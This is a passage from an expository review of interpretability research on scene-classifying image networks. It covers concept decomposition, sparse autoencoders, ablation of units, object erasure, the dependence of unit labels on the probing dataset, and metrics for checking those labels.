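| Bed | 5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (4, 3, 0) | 4×3 + 3×1 = 15 | 60% |
| Lamp | 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 2) | 2×2.5 = 5 | 20% |
| Remainder | (3, −4, 0) | 3×3 − 4×1 = 5 | 20% |
| Bedroom | (7, −1, 2) | 25 | 100% |

The remainder is perpendicular to both concept directions, so no other amounts of "bed" and "lamp" would fit better. The shares depend on the photograph. If the activations were (1, 2, 0), bed would contribute 10 and the remainder −5, for a total of 5, and bed's share would be 200%. Percentages are therefore easy to read only when every part is positive.

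Unlike the other methods, this one has scene classifiers among its main tests. Zhou, Sun and colleagues applied it to AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 trained on Places365, and to versions trained on ImageNet. For one photograph of a living room, wall contributed 24.8% of the score, sofa 9.3% and table 6.25%, with a remainder of 40.2%. For a topiary garden, hedge contributed 21.0%, "tail" 6.6% and "sheep" 4.5%. Gardeners often cut topiary into animal shapes, so the last two labels may reflect real features of the picture.

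The method also shows differences between networks that give the same answer. All four networks associated "shoe shop" with shoes, but VGG-16 also associated it with boots and price tags, and AlexNet with glass and check-in desks. VGG-16 correctly recognised one crosswalk partly from evidence labelled "airplane". A ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 both misclassified a photograph of a recreation room with a table covered in playing cards. The ResNet-18 predicted "art school", with evidence labelled "hand", "paper" and "drawing", while the VGG-16 predicted "cafeteria", with evidence labelled "table", "chair" and "map".

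The great strength of this method is that the parts add up exactly to the score the network computes, but the concept names given to those parts can still be misleading. If the "bed" probe has actually learned to recognise bedrooms, its direction will lie close to the "bedroom" weights and receive a large share of the score. If the directions for "headboard" and "bed" nearly coincide, the program may list only one, although both fit about equally well.

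People found the explanations more reasonable than heat maps or Network Dissection's labels, but they could only judge whether the concepts suited the scene. One rater preferred an explanation because it "explains more items that are usually in a locker room". An explanation could receive the same praise even if the network recognised locker rooms by their tiles and the method mislabelled that evidence.

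For ResNet-50, the remainder averaged 65.9%, even with 660 concepts to choose from. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the concepts they could name. *ELUDE* (2022) supports this conclusion with a different method, which tries to reproduce the predictions of a Places365 ResNet-18 from the labelled attributes of each photograph. On ADE20K, the network predicted 121 scenes more than 25 times each, but the method never predicted 46 of them from the attributes alone. The unexplained part may include objects absent from the lists, and layouts or textures with no common name.

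### Sparse autoencoders: finding directions without a concept list

All four methods require a researcher to choose the concepts first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from the activations alone, and people or programs name them afterwards. It is a small network that converts a layer's activations $a$ into a longer list of features and then tries to rebuild $a$ from them:

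$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_E^{\top} a), \qquad \hat a = W_D^{\top} z, \qquad \text{loss} = \|\hat a - a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first part of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises active features, so training favours having only a few features active for any image.

An autoencoder can separate more concepts than the layer has units. For example, a layer with two units can have three directions spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for beds, (−0.5, 0.87) for snow and (−0.5, −0.87) for aeroplanes. A photograph with a bed of strength 2 produces the activations (2, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0, so the autoencoder detects only the bed. If a photograph contained both a bed and snow at strength 2, the features would be 1, 1 and 0, so the autoencoder would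 detect the right concepts but at half their strength. The approach therefore works best when concepts seldom occur together, so it suits beds and aeroplanes better than beds and pillows.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) applied this method to CLIP in *Discover-then-Name*. They trained the autoencoder on general web photographs and named each feature with whichever of 20,000 words had the CLIP representation closest to the feature's direction. They then trained a linear classifier to recognise the Places365 scenes from the features.

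| CLIP image network | Classifier on CLIP's original output | Classifier on the autoencoder's features | CLIP with class names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.4% | 53.5% | 38.7% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 55.1% | 55.1% | 41.2% |

Converting the activations into sparse features lost almost none of the information that a linear classifier needs to recognise scenes. For two photographs of junkyards, the most influential feature was "corrosion", followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other. Other features that influenced "junkyard" included "abandoned", which an object outline can't capture, and "toaster", which Rao and colleagues attribute to a corroded surface.

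The features' names can be wrong, but the accuracy does not depend on them. When the researchers removed "bridge" from the word list, two bridge features were named "prague" and "lisbon" instead. People found the features more consistent than CLIP's original units. However, features whose directions matched no word closely often had no clear theme, so sparsity does not guarantee that a feature means anything to people.

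An intervention gives better evidence that some of the names are right. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using photographs in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. Accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 71.3% to 86.6% when they kept only the features with bird-related names, and fell to 28.5% when they removed those features instead. The classifier clearly used the bird features, but the test doesn't show how a network trained on Places recognises scenes. The autoencoder also used CLIP's final output rather than an intermediate layer.

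Later work examines vision transformers. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains autoencoders on the activations for individual image patches in an intermediate layer, and treats each feature as a hypothesis to test. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compares four designs of sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, using photographs from ten ImageNet classes, including churches. One design produced separate features for windows and stairs in the church pictures, as well as for foreground and background. Such concepts matter for scenes, but one class of building is a small sample, and DINOv2 was not trained to name places.

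*Sparse CLIP* (2026) seeks sparse features during CLIP's own training, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) checks autoencoders against labelled concepts. There still seems to be no published test of a sparse autoencoder on the intermediate layers of a network trained to classify scenes. Such a test could use the Places365 networks that Zhou, Sun and colleagues used to check whether features learned without a concept list account for any of the 65.9% that their named concepts left unexplained.

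## Does the network use the concepts that its units detect?

A unit can detect beds accurately and still have no effect on whether the network labels an image "bedroom". Researchers usually test for an effect by ablation, which means silencing the unit and counting how many more held-out images the network misclassifies. In 2018, two groups ran such tests and drew apparently opposite conclusions about whether selective units matter.

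### The dispute over selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over the other classes. A unit that is equally active for every class scores 0, and one that is active for only one class scores 1.

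Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time in three networks, which classify handwritten digits, small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet photographs. Silencing selective units did no more damage than silencing others. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.10 in the digit network and −0.43 in the ten-class network, where the negative relationship came almost entirely from the early layers. They concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying such units may mislead researchers.

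This measure is of selectivity for classes, and a unit can detect a concept perfectly without being very selective for any one class. For example, a perfect wall detector in a network with 365 scene classes might have an average activation of 4 in each of 150 indoor classes and 0 in the rest. Its average over the other 364 classes is 149 × 4/364, or 1.64, so its selectivity is only (4 − 1.64)/(4 + 1.64) = 0.42. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not measure selectivity for features, so their results may not apply to units that detect beds or snow.

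Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring the loss of accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, they silenced a conv5 unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Silencing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. Such losses barely affect overall accuracy because it averages over all 365 classes, so a 23-point drop in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

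Silencing any one conv5 unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the units, accuracy on at least one class fell by more than 10 points. The drop in the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will do badly by chance. If removing a unit corrected 3% of the answers and spoiled another 3%, both at random, the worst-hit class would typically lose about 7 points, given 100 images per class.

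Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer, much as in the earlier test of whether single units are special, and removed random directions instead of units. This reduced accuracy on the worst-hit classes less than removing units did, even though a class was just as likely to be singled out by chance.

The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to. In the scene network, too, silencing a more class-selective unit reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. A higher IoU between a unit and its best-matching concept was also associated with a larger loss in the worst-hit class, though less strongly, perhaps because a unit that detects beds or walls contributes to many classes.

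### Removing several units

Silencing one unit that detects beds may barely change accuracy if another bed unit can make up for it. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed units greedily, at each step silencing the remaining unit whose loss lowered a chosen class's accuracy most. This way, they could find a second bed unit after silencing the first.

On average, removing five units in this way lowered accuracy on a class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference. The losses from targeted removal are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers describe measuring accuracy only on the validation images, and a unit can seem the most damaging to remove partly by chance. They are still far greater than the losses from random removal.

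How much a network depends on single units also varies with its training. Adding dropout to conv5 greatly reduced the damage that silencing any one of its units did to the most affected class. It also left the layer with far fewer units that matched a concept, but lowered overall accuracy by only about 2 points. But single units in conv4 became more important, so the dependence had partly moved to that layer.

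Ablation can show which units a trained network depends on, but not whether it had to learn units of that kind. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by rewarding or penalising average class selectivity in the training objective. A ResNet-20 that classifies small pictures into ten classes was just as accurate when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about 2 percentage points when selectivity was reduced almost to zero. In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, penalising selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points.

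Class-selective units are therefore not essential for recognising images, at least in those networks. Their role may change during training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning in the early epochs. None of this contradicts the results for the bed unit, because a network that could have learned to recognise bedrooms without a bed unit may still depend on the one it has.

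### Twenty units and a ski resort

Bau and colleagues did the most detailed ablation of a scene classifier. They silenced each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 in turn and ranked the units by how much worse the network then recognized ski resorts. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed whole groups of units and measured balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing.

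| Units removed | Balanced accuracy on "ski resort" | Top-1 accuracy on all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The full network seldom mistakes another scene for a ski resort, so the first three scores correspond to recognising about 63, 28 and 7 of the 100 ski resort photographs. The drop from 63 to 7 accounts for about a fifth of the fall in overall accuracy from 53.3% to 52.6%. The network must also have recognised about 200 fewer photographs of other scenes, so the twenty units help it recognise those scenes too.

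The bottom row is harder to interpret. Bau and colleagues conclude that the network gets most of its performance on ski resorts from a few units, because its balanced accuracy falls by only 3.7 points when just those 20 remain. But with only those units, the network misclassifies nearly 98% of all photographs, and it may label some of them "ski resort". If it recognised 80 of the 100 ski resorts and also gave that label to a quarter of all other photographs, its balanced accuracy would be about 77.5%. The 20 units may therefore be enough to separate ski resorts from most other scenes but not enough to identify them reliably.

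Removing the least important units could improve accuracy on ski resorts. Some of those units presumably support competing classes, so the network is more likely to choose "ski resort" without them.

The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the drop to 53.5% on validation images, so chance in selecting the units cannot explain the drop.

Bau and colleagues found a similar result when they repeated the experiment for all 365 classes, ranking the units separately for each. Removing the 20 most important units reduced balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, meaning the network recognised only about 6% of the photographs in the class. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

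Units that rank among the four most important for many classes tend to have a higher IoU with their concept than units that are important to one class or none. This suggests that the network makes heavy use of the units that people can name. The pattern could also arise because common, large objects help identify many scenes and make a high IoU easier to reach.

Detecting concepts well does not guarantee correct classification. *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Xie, Sarker and colleagues, 2017) studied an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 16 kinds of scene. For each object in a photograph, the researchers searched for the group of units whose combined response best covered it. Across the 16 scenes, the average quality of these matches had a correlation of 0.19 with the network's accuracy, which is indistinguishable from no relationship in a sample that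 small.

Airport terminals illustrate why. The network's units covered floors and ceilings well, but these appear in most indoor scenes and do little to identify a terminal. Xie and colleagues found better support for the idea that accuracy is higher when units match concepts common within a scene. The correlation was 0.44, though this too could easily arise by chance among 16 scenes.

### Changing the photograph instead of the network

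If certain units are important for a class, a change to the photograph that alters the network's answer should usually change those units' activations too. Bau and colleagues tested this with adversarial changes, such as the imperceptible one that made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. They used an algorithm to make such changes to 1,000 images, with various wrong classes as targets. The units whose peak activations changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original class or the target class.

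This supports the ablation results without forcing any unit to zero. It is weaker evidence about the labels, because the algorithm searches for any pixel changes that move the class scores. It would therefore change the activations of influential units whether they detected snow or something with no name. Units with generally high activations may also show larger changes, because the researchers compared absolute differences.

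The ski resort example is a problem for the label "snow". The unit became less active although the snow in the photograph looked the same to people, so it must respond to some pattern that usually accompanies snow but that an algorithm can remove without visibly changing the snow.

Mu and Andreas chose visible changes to photographs by reading the formulas of units in the same Places365 ResNet-18 as before. For each scene, they looked at the units with the largest positive weights in the class score, picked one whose formula seemed odd, and edited a photograph by hand to activate that unit or make it less active.

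One unit that supports "swimming hole" has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Making the water in a swimming hole blue changed the prediction to "grotto". A unit that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Pasting a patch into an image of a street changed the prediction to "fire escape", though less reliably when the patch's size and position varied. Very small patches generally left the original prediction unchanged.

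These edits test the descriptions more directly than ablation does, because the researchers used a formula to predict what would happen to a new image, and the prediction could have failed. Few people would guess without the formula that an igloo makes a corridor look like a clean room to the network.

However, Mu and Andreas present only a few selected examples and give no overall success rate. Pasting in another white, domed object might also have worked as well as the igloo. A patch affects every unit in the network, so the unit used to choose the edit may not be the one that changed the answer.

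Blue water also changed the answer to "grotto" in several other networks trained on Places365, even though those networks lack the ResNet-18's unit. Mu and Andreas suggest that all the networks learned the same bias from the training photographs. The igloo did not have the same effect across networks, so that error seems specific to the ResNet-18. Mu and Andreas also warn against treating such explanations as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

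### Erasing objects from scenes

Removing a concept from a photograph tests more directly whether the network relies on it. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2014 to produce their minimal images, but the result can depend on what replaces the object. Covering a bed with a grey patch, for example, also adds a grey shape that no training photograph contained.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much it matters what replaces the erased pixels. They erased the birds from 1,000 ImageNet photographs in four ways, including inpainting, in which a second network fills the gap with plausible background. They then tested how often a classifier still named the right kind of bird.

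| What replaced the bird | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (bird left in place) | 92.3% |
| A blurred version | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A blurred bird keeps much of the information that the classifier uses. Noise gives the lowest accuracy, but that does not make it the best method, because it may also disrupt recognition of everything around it. In a related test, the researchers greyed out random parts of photographs, and the network classified about a fifth of the altered images as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or one type of mushroom, which reflects the grey areas more than the missing objects.

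The problem also affects scene classifiers. Agarwal and Nguyen made heat maps for a Places365 ResNet-50 by sliding a grey patch across each photograph and recording how the class probability changed. To evaluate the maps, they blanked out more and more pixels, starting with those marked as most important, and averaged the class probability, so a lower score is better. The grey-patch maps scored 0.256, worse than the 0.215 for random maps. Using inpainted patches instead of grey ones improved the score to 0.194. This evaluation has a similar weakness, since it also blanks out pixels.

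More recent studies use inpainting on complex scenes, but test other kinds of network. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) removed objects from photographs in two datasets, including ADE20K, and found that this made networks worse at recognising or outlining other objects. *What Do They See?* (2026) erased objects one at a time from road scenes to test driving models. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did the same to test models that describe pictures in words, and fourteen people checked that the objects were gone.

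That last study left out skies, seas, walls and ground, because removing such large regions changes the whole picture or produces obvious errors. This is a serious limitation for studying scene classifiers. Inpainting could remove a house from a photograph of a ski resort, but the snow may cover half the image, and replacing it with anything else would turn the scene into a different place.

The studies that do measure scene labels suggest that a single object's importance varies greatly. *Object-Level Context Modeling For Scene Classification with Context-CNN* (2017) describes a classifier that processes boxes around objects one after another. Covering the first box reduced its accuracy from 89.0% to 63.3%. This classifier receives objects as its input, so it has to rely on them more than an ordinary network does.

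In *Indoor Scene Recognition in 3D*, Huang, Usvyatsov and Schindler (2020) found much smaller effects in a network that classifies 3D scans of rooms. Removing all objects of one kind made little difference for most types of room, but objects as a group were very informative. A classifier that received only the proportions of each kind of object and surface, with no shapes or positions, was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 90.3% for the best network with the full scans. Rooms seem to contain many clues that can replace one another, so a small drop in accuracy after erasing beds would not show that a network ignores beds. A deleted bed may also leave a bed-shaped gap in the scan that the network could recognize.

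Researchers can change a concept's appearance instead of erasing it. This approach also works for large surfaces, which are difficult to erase. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) used one network to find every region of a concept, such as grass, and another to give those regions a new style, such as snow. In an ImageNet VGG-16, altering the grass lowered accuracy on "croquet ball" by 25 points and left accuracy on "collie" unchanged. This shows that the network is sensitive to how the grass looks, but the new style changes colour and texture together, so either could be responsible.

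In *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022) created pictures of rooms with four pieces of furniture, then either moved the furniture or replaced each piece with another of the same kind. In four types of network trained on Places365, the early layers responded more to moving the furniture and the later layers more to replacing it.

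Tang and colleagues replaced a lamp with a different lamp, so both pictures contained the same concepts. A layer that registered only the presence of a lamp would not have responded, so the later layers must be sensitive to the appearance of particular objects. The study also measured changes in activations, not in the predicted scene. For both reasons, it does not show that the later layers rely on objects more than on layout. The same pattern occurred in networks trained on ImageNet, so it does not depend on learning to classify scenes.

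### Does a unit's label explain why it matters?

The ablation experiments leave little doubt that some units help the network recognize particular scenes, but it is much less certain that the snow unit helps because it detects snow.

Part of the uncertainty comes from setting units to zero. Zero is an ordinary value for a single unit, which is often inactive over much of an image. But a ski resort photograph with active mountain and tree units and a snow unit set to zero everywhere may be unlike anything in training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that the network was trained with the silenced unit present. The later layers might then give a wrong answer because the combination is strange, rather than because they lack evidence of snow. The size of a loss also depends on the replacement value. In the ten-class picture network, Morcos and colleagues found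 that replacing activations with their average did more damage than replacing them with zero. Bau and colleagues report results only for zero.

Compensation by other units cannot explain a large loss, but it does affect which 20 units were chosen for each scene, because Bau and colleagues ranked the units by silencing them one at a time. If three units detect ski lifts equally well, removing any one may do no harm, and all three could rank among the 492 "least important" units. The top 20 are therefore not a complete list of what the network uses.

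A more basic problem is that the researchers selected units for their effect on the answer "ski resort" and only then looked up their labels. To support that answer, a unit generally has to be active in photographs of ski resorts, which mostly contain snow, mountains, trees and buildings. Whatever the unit responds to, its active region will probably overlap with one of these. A unit that detected bright, smooth surfaces could get the label "snow", and one that detected jagged outlines could get "mountain". We would therefore expect sensible labels even if the network relied on brightness and outlines.

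A better test uses a unit's label to predict which scene class the unit affects most. Zhou and colleagues came close to this with five AlexNets trained from different starting weights. They used the conv5 units of three networks to learn how a unit's IoU scores for 1,198 concepts relate to the scene it affects most. They then predicted that scene for each unit in the other two networks. The predictions were right for 38.7% of the units, compared with about 0.3% for random guesses among the 365 classes.

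This is good evidence that what a unit matches is related to what it does. But the concepts included whole scenes such as "bedroom", so some predictions may have needed no information about objects. Predictions from class selectivity, which don't use concepts, were right for 38.1% of units, a difference of only three of the 512 units in the two test networks. Knowing which concept a unit matches was therefore about as useful for these predictions as knowing which scenes activate it.

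### What would stronger evidence look like?

An experiment could test the link between the object, the unit and the network's answer in the same photographs. Researchers would first establish the bed unit's label on a separate set of images. They would then erase the beds from bedroom photographs by inpainting and check whether the unit's activity and the "bedroom" score both fell more than after erasing another object of similar size.

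Next, they would run the erased photograph through the network again, but give the bed unit the activations that it had for the original photograph. If the network relies on this unit to detect the bed, the score should partly recover:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{s_{\text{restored}} - s_{\text{erased}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{erased}}}.$$

Suppose the probability of "bedroom" is 0.70 for the original photograph, 0.30 with the bed erased, and 0.42 with the bed still erased but the unit's original activations restored. Erasing the bed lowers the probability by 0.40, and restoring the unit recovers 0.12, or 30% of that drop. Restoring a similarly active unit with a different label should have much less effect.

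Researchers could also silence the bed unit only at the positions the bed covers, and then only at all the other positions. If the label is right, silencing the unit on the bed should do nearly all the damage to scene recognition. If most of the damage comes from other positions, the network is using the unit's response to something else, such as curtains or carpet. This test doesn't change the photograph, so inpainting errors could not affect it.

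Some existing experiments use parts of this design. Bau and colleagues chose units by label in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they silenced the 20 units that best matched trees, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures, while buildings stayed the same. The units' label therefore matched their effect on the pictures. However, a tree unit in such a network helps to draw trees, which is a different role from helping to recognise a scene.

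Santurkar and colleagues changed how classifiers process a concept by adjusting the weights of one layer. For example, they made the layer's output for a snowy road the same as for an ordinary road. They tested such edits on networks including a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using as few as three example images from a single class. The edits often corrected more than 20% of the errors that the altered concept had caused in other classes, whereas ordinary retraining on the same examples usually lowered accuracy on those classes. This transfer to other classes suggests that the later layers use a shared representation of the concept.

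But the edits worked even better when the researchers applied them to the whole image instead of only the region containing the concept, so the edits' success does not prove that they changed only the network's treatment of that concept.

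## How can a unit's label be checked, and how often do labels fail?

A label such as "bed" predicts which images will activate a unit, so researchers can check the label by testing that prediction. The failure rate depends on which images they use and how they score the match between the label and the unit's activations.

### Different images, different labels

A labelling method can find a concept only if the probing dataset contains it. To measure how much the choice of dataset matters, Ramaswamy and colleagues applied Network Dissection to the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both datasets are part of Broden.

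Of the layer's 512 units, 123 passed the IoU threshold of 0.04 with both datasets. About half of these received very different labels on the two datasets (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix). Six units matched "bed" on ADE20K, and only one of them kept that label on Pascal.

| Unit | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | bed | 0.151 | bed | 0.075 |
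| 248 | bed | 0.127 | television | 0.063 |
| 412 | bed | 0.079 | aeroplane | 0.086 |
| 430 | bed | 0.078 | bedclothes | 0.042 |
| 383 | bed | 0.069 | curtain | 0.079 |
| 419 | bed | 0.061 | television | 0.054 |

Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20K's show whole bedrooms. This may explain some of the label changes, but it hardly explains the aeroplane label. Seven other units matched "pool table" on ADE20K, and on Pascal they matched seven different labels, including horse, food and motorbike. "Pool table" was also the best single-word label for fifteen units in the ResNet-18 that Mu and Andreas studied, so units with this label may often respond to something that ADE20K has no label for.

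Some of these units could be polysemantic, responding to both pool tables and horses, for example. Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected this explanation because both labels passed the threshold for only 7 of the 69 units. But that check works only if each dataset has enough examples of both concepts. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and only 0.5% of ADE20K images, and a very rare concept cannot reach an IoU of 0.04 however reliably the unit responds to it.

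Explanations of whole scene classes also changed with the dataset. The researchers fitted a linear model that predicted the network's answer from the labelled objects in each image. With ADE20K, the most important concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were "plaything" and road. Bed was the most important concept for bedrooms with both datasets, but the next four were all different.

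One research team recommends probing a network with images that resemble its training images. To measure the resemblance, the team retrained only the network's final layer on the probing images and counted how often the new layer reproduced the original network's predictions. The two matched 75.7% of the time with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. ADE20K is therefore the better choice for a Places network, but even with access to every unit, the layer trained on its images failed to reproduce about a quarter of the predictions.

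A label can also depend on a small part of the dataset. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023), researchers altered images to change the label of a unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Altering 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images, or 4%, changed the unit's Network Dissection label from "bus" to "bed". Altering 800 of the 36,500 Places365 validation images, or about 2%, did the same to its MILAN description. Such changes are unlikely to happen by accident.

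One way to express this uncertainty is to give each unit several possible labels. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes labelling a unit on many resampled versions of the probing dataset and keeping a set of concepts that has a known probability of including the right one. Resampling can reveal that a label depends on a few images, but it cannot add a concept, such as horses, that the dataset lacks.

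### Can a scene be easier to learn than its parts?

The concepts used to explain a scene class are often harder to learn than the class itself, which casts doubt on the explanation. For example, the toilets and showers in an explanation of "bathroom" were harder to learn than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each Broden concept and compared its average precision with the scene classifier's average precision for each class. To make rare and common concepts comparable, they adjusted the scores as if each concept or class appeared in one image out of 365. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes.

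They then took ten random scenes and, for each, the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation under Interpretable Basis Decomposition. For every scene, at least one of these concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself.

| Scene | Scene's score | Scores of the concepts in its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 33.9% | work surface 24.8%, stove 18.2%, cabinet 10.3%, refrigerator 8.8%, doorframe 2.8% |
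| Art gallery | 27.4% | binder 42.6%, drawing 10.8%, painting 10.5%, frame 2.5%, sculpture 0.7% |
| Water park | 38.3% | roller coaster 73.0%, hot tub 59.1%, playground 44.9%, ride 38.0%, swimming pool 36.7% |

The concept classifiers used activations from an ImageNet network, but the researchers found no significant difference when they tried activations from a Places365 network.

The difference in training data is a more serious problem for the comparison. The scene classifier learned from thousands of photographs of each class, while some concepts had barely more than ten examples. A low score may therefore mean only that the concept classifier had too few examples.

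A hard-to-learn concept is a reason to be suspicious of an explanation, but it does not prove the explanation wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue for a stricter rule, that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. Art galleries give a reason to doubt that rule. "Painting" scores only 10.5%, yet paintings remained in 81% of Places-CNN's minimal images of art galleries. A network can make use of a wall full of large paintings without being able to find every small picture in a living room.

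### How many concepts can people use?

An accurate explanation is of little use if it is too long to follow. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 online workers. Some saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, marked which ones were present, and chose which of four scenes the network had predicted. The explanations gave each scene a score based on the marked concepts. Another group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

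| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Accuracy at predicting the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, accuracy is based on the scene that scored highest given the concepts each person marked. Random guessing would give 25%. The three results are close to one another and barely higher than the result for example photographs, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

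The workers then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing how often each type matched the network's answer. Most (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. The researchers therefore recommend an upper limit of 32. The evidence for that exact number is weak, since people already recognised fewer concepts at 16 than at 8. However, there is little support for showing hundreds at once.

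### Why top-activating images are not enough

Most human checks of a unit's label use only the images that activate the unit most. Raters can reject a label that doesn't fit those images, but they can't tell whether the concept also appears in thousands of images that leave the unit inactive.

Suppose a unit is active in 100 of 10,000 images, and researchers want to test the label "bed".

| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
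|---|---|---|---|
| Bed in the image | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| No bed | 10 | 9,870 | 9,880 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a label as a prediction of when the unit will be active. This gives

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{active images with the concept}}{\text{active images}} = \frac{90}{100}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{active images with the concept}}{\text{images with the concept}} = \frac{90}{120}.$$

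Zhou and colleagues used "precision" the other way round in 2014, so their precision corresponds to recall here.

Correlation uses all four cells of the table. If $N$ is the number of images, $A$ the number that activate the unit, $C$ the number with the concept and $B$ the number with both, then

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{NB - AC}{\sqrt{A(N-A)\,C(N-C)}}.$$

Another common measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half.

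Two other possible labels for the same unit are "furniture", which is broader than "bed", and "bunk bed", which is narrower. Furniture appears in 2,000 images, including all 100 that activate the unit. Bunk beds appear in only 20 images, all of which activate it.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 100% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Bed | 90% | 75% | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
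| Bunk bed | 20% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

"Furniture" scores highest on recall, because every top image contains some. "Bunk bed" scores highest on precision and AUC, although it accounts for only a fifth of the images that activate the unit. "Bed" ranks first only on IoU and correlation. Ordinary accuracy would be almost useless here, as it was for ski resorts, because most images neither contain the concept nor activate the unit.

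IoU needs a cut-off to decide which images activate a unit, whereas correlation can use the full range of activations, including the weaker responses that La Rosa and colleagues found to matter in scene networks.

Human studies usually measure recall because raters then need to see only a unit's top images. Other measures require judgements about images of all kinds, most of which do not contain the concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate how well a label fits across all images by using importance sampling to choose the most valuable images to show raters. This cuts the cost by a factor of about 30 compared with sampling images evenly.

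### Which measures can detect a bad label?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 measures by making good labels worse. In the missing-labels test, they randomly unmarked half of the images marked as containing the right concept, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they marked random additional images until the number of marked images had doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score after either change. A measure passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units on average.

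The tests covered eight sets of units, two of them from a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. For each measure, the table gives the share of the 512 units in that network's last hidden layer whose score dropped.

| Measure | Score drops with missing labels | Score drops with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 0% |
| Precision | 45% | 100% |
| AUC, as in the example above | 50% | 100% |
| Difference in average activation | 45% | 100% |
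| Area under the precision–recall curve | 97% | 100% |
| IoU | 99.8% | 100% |
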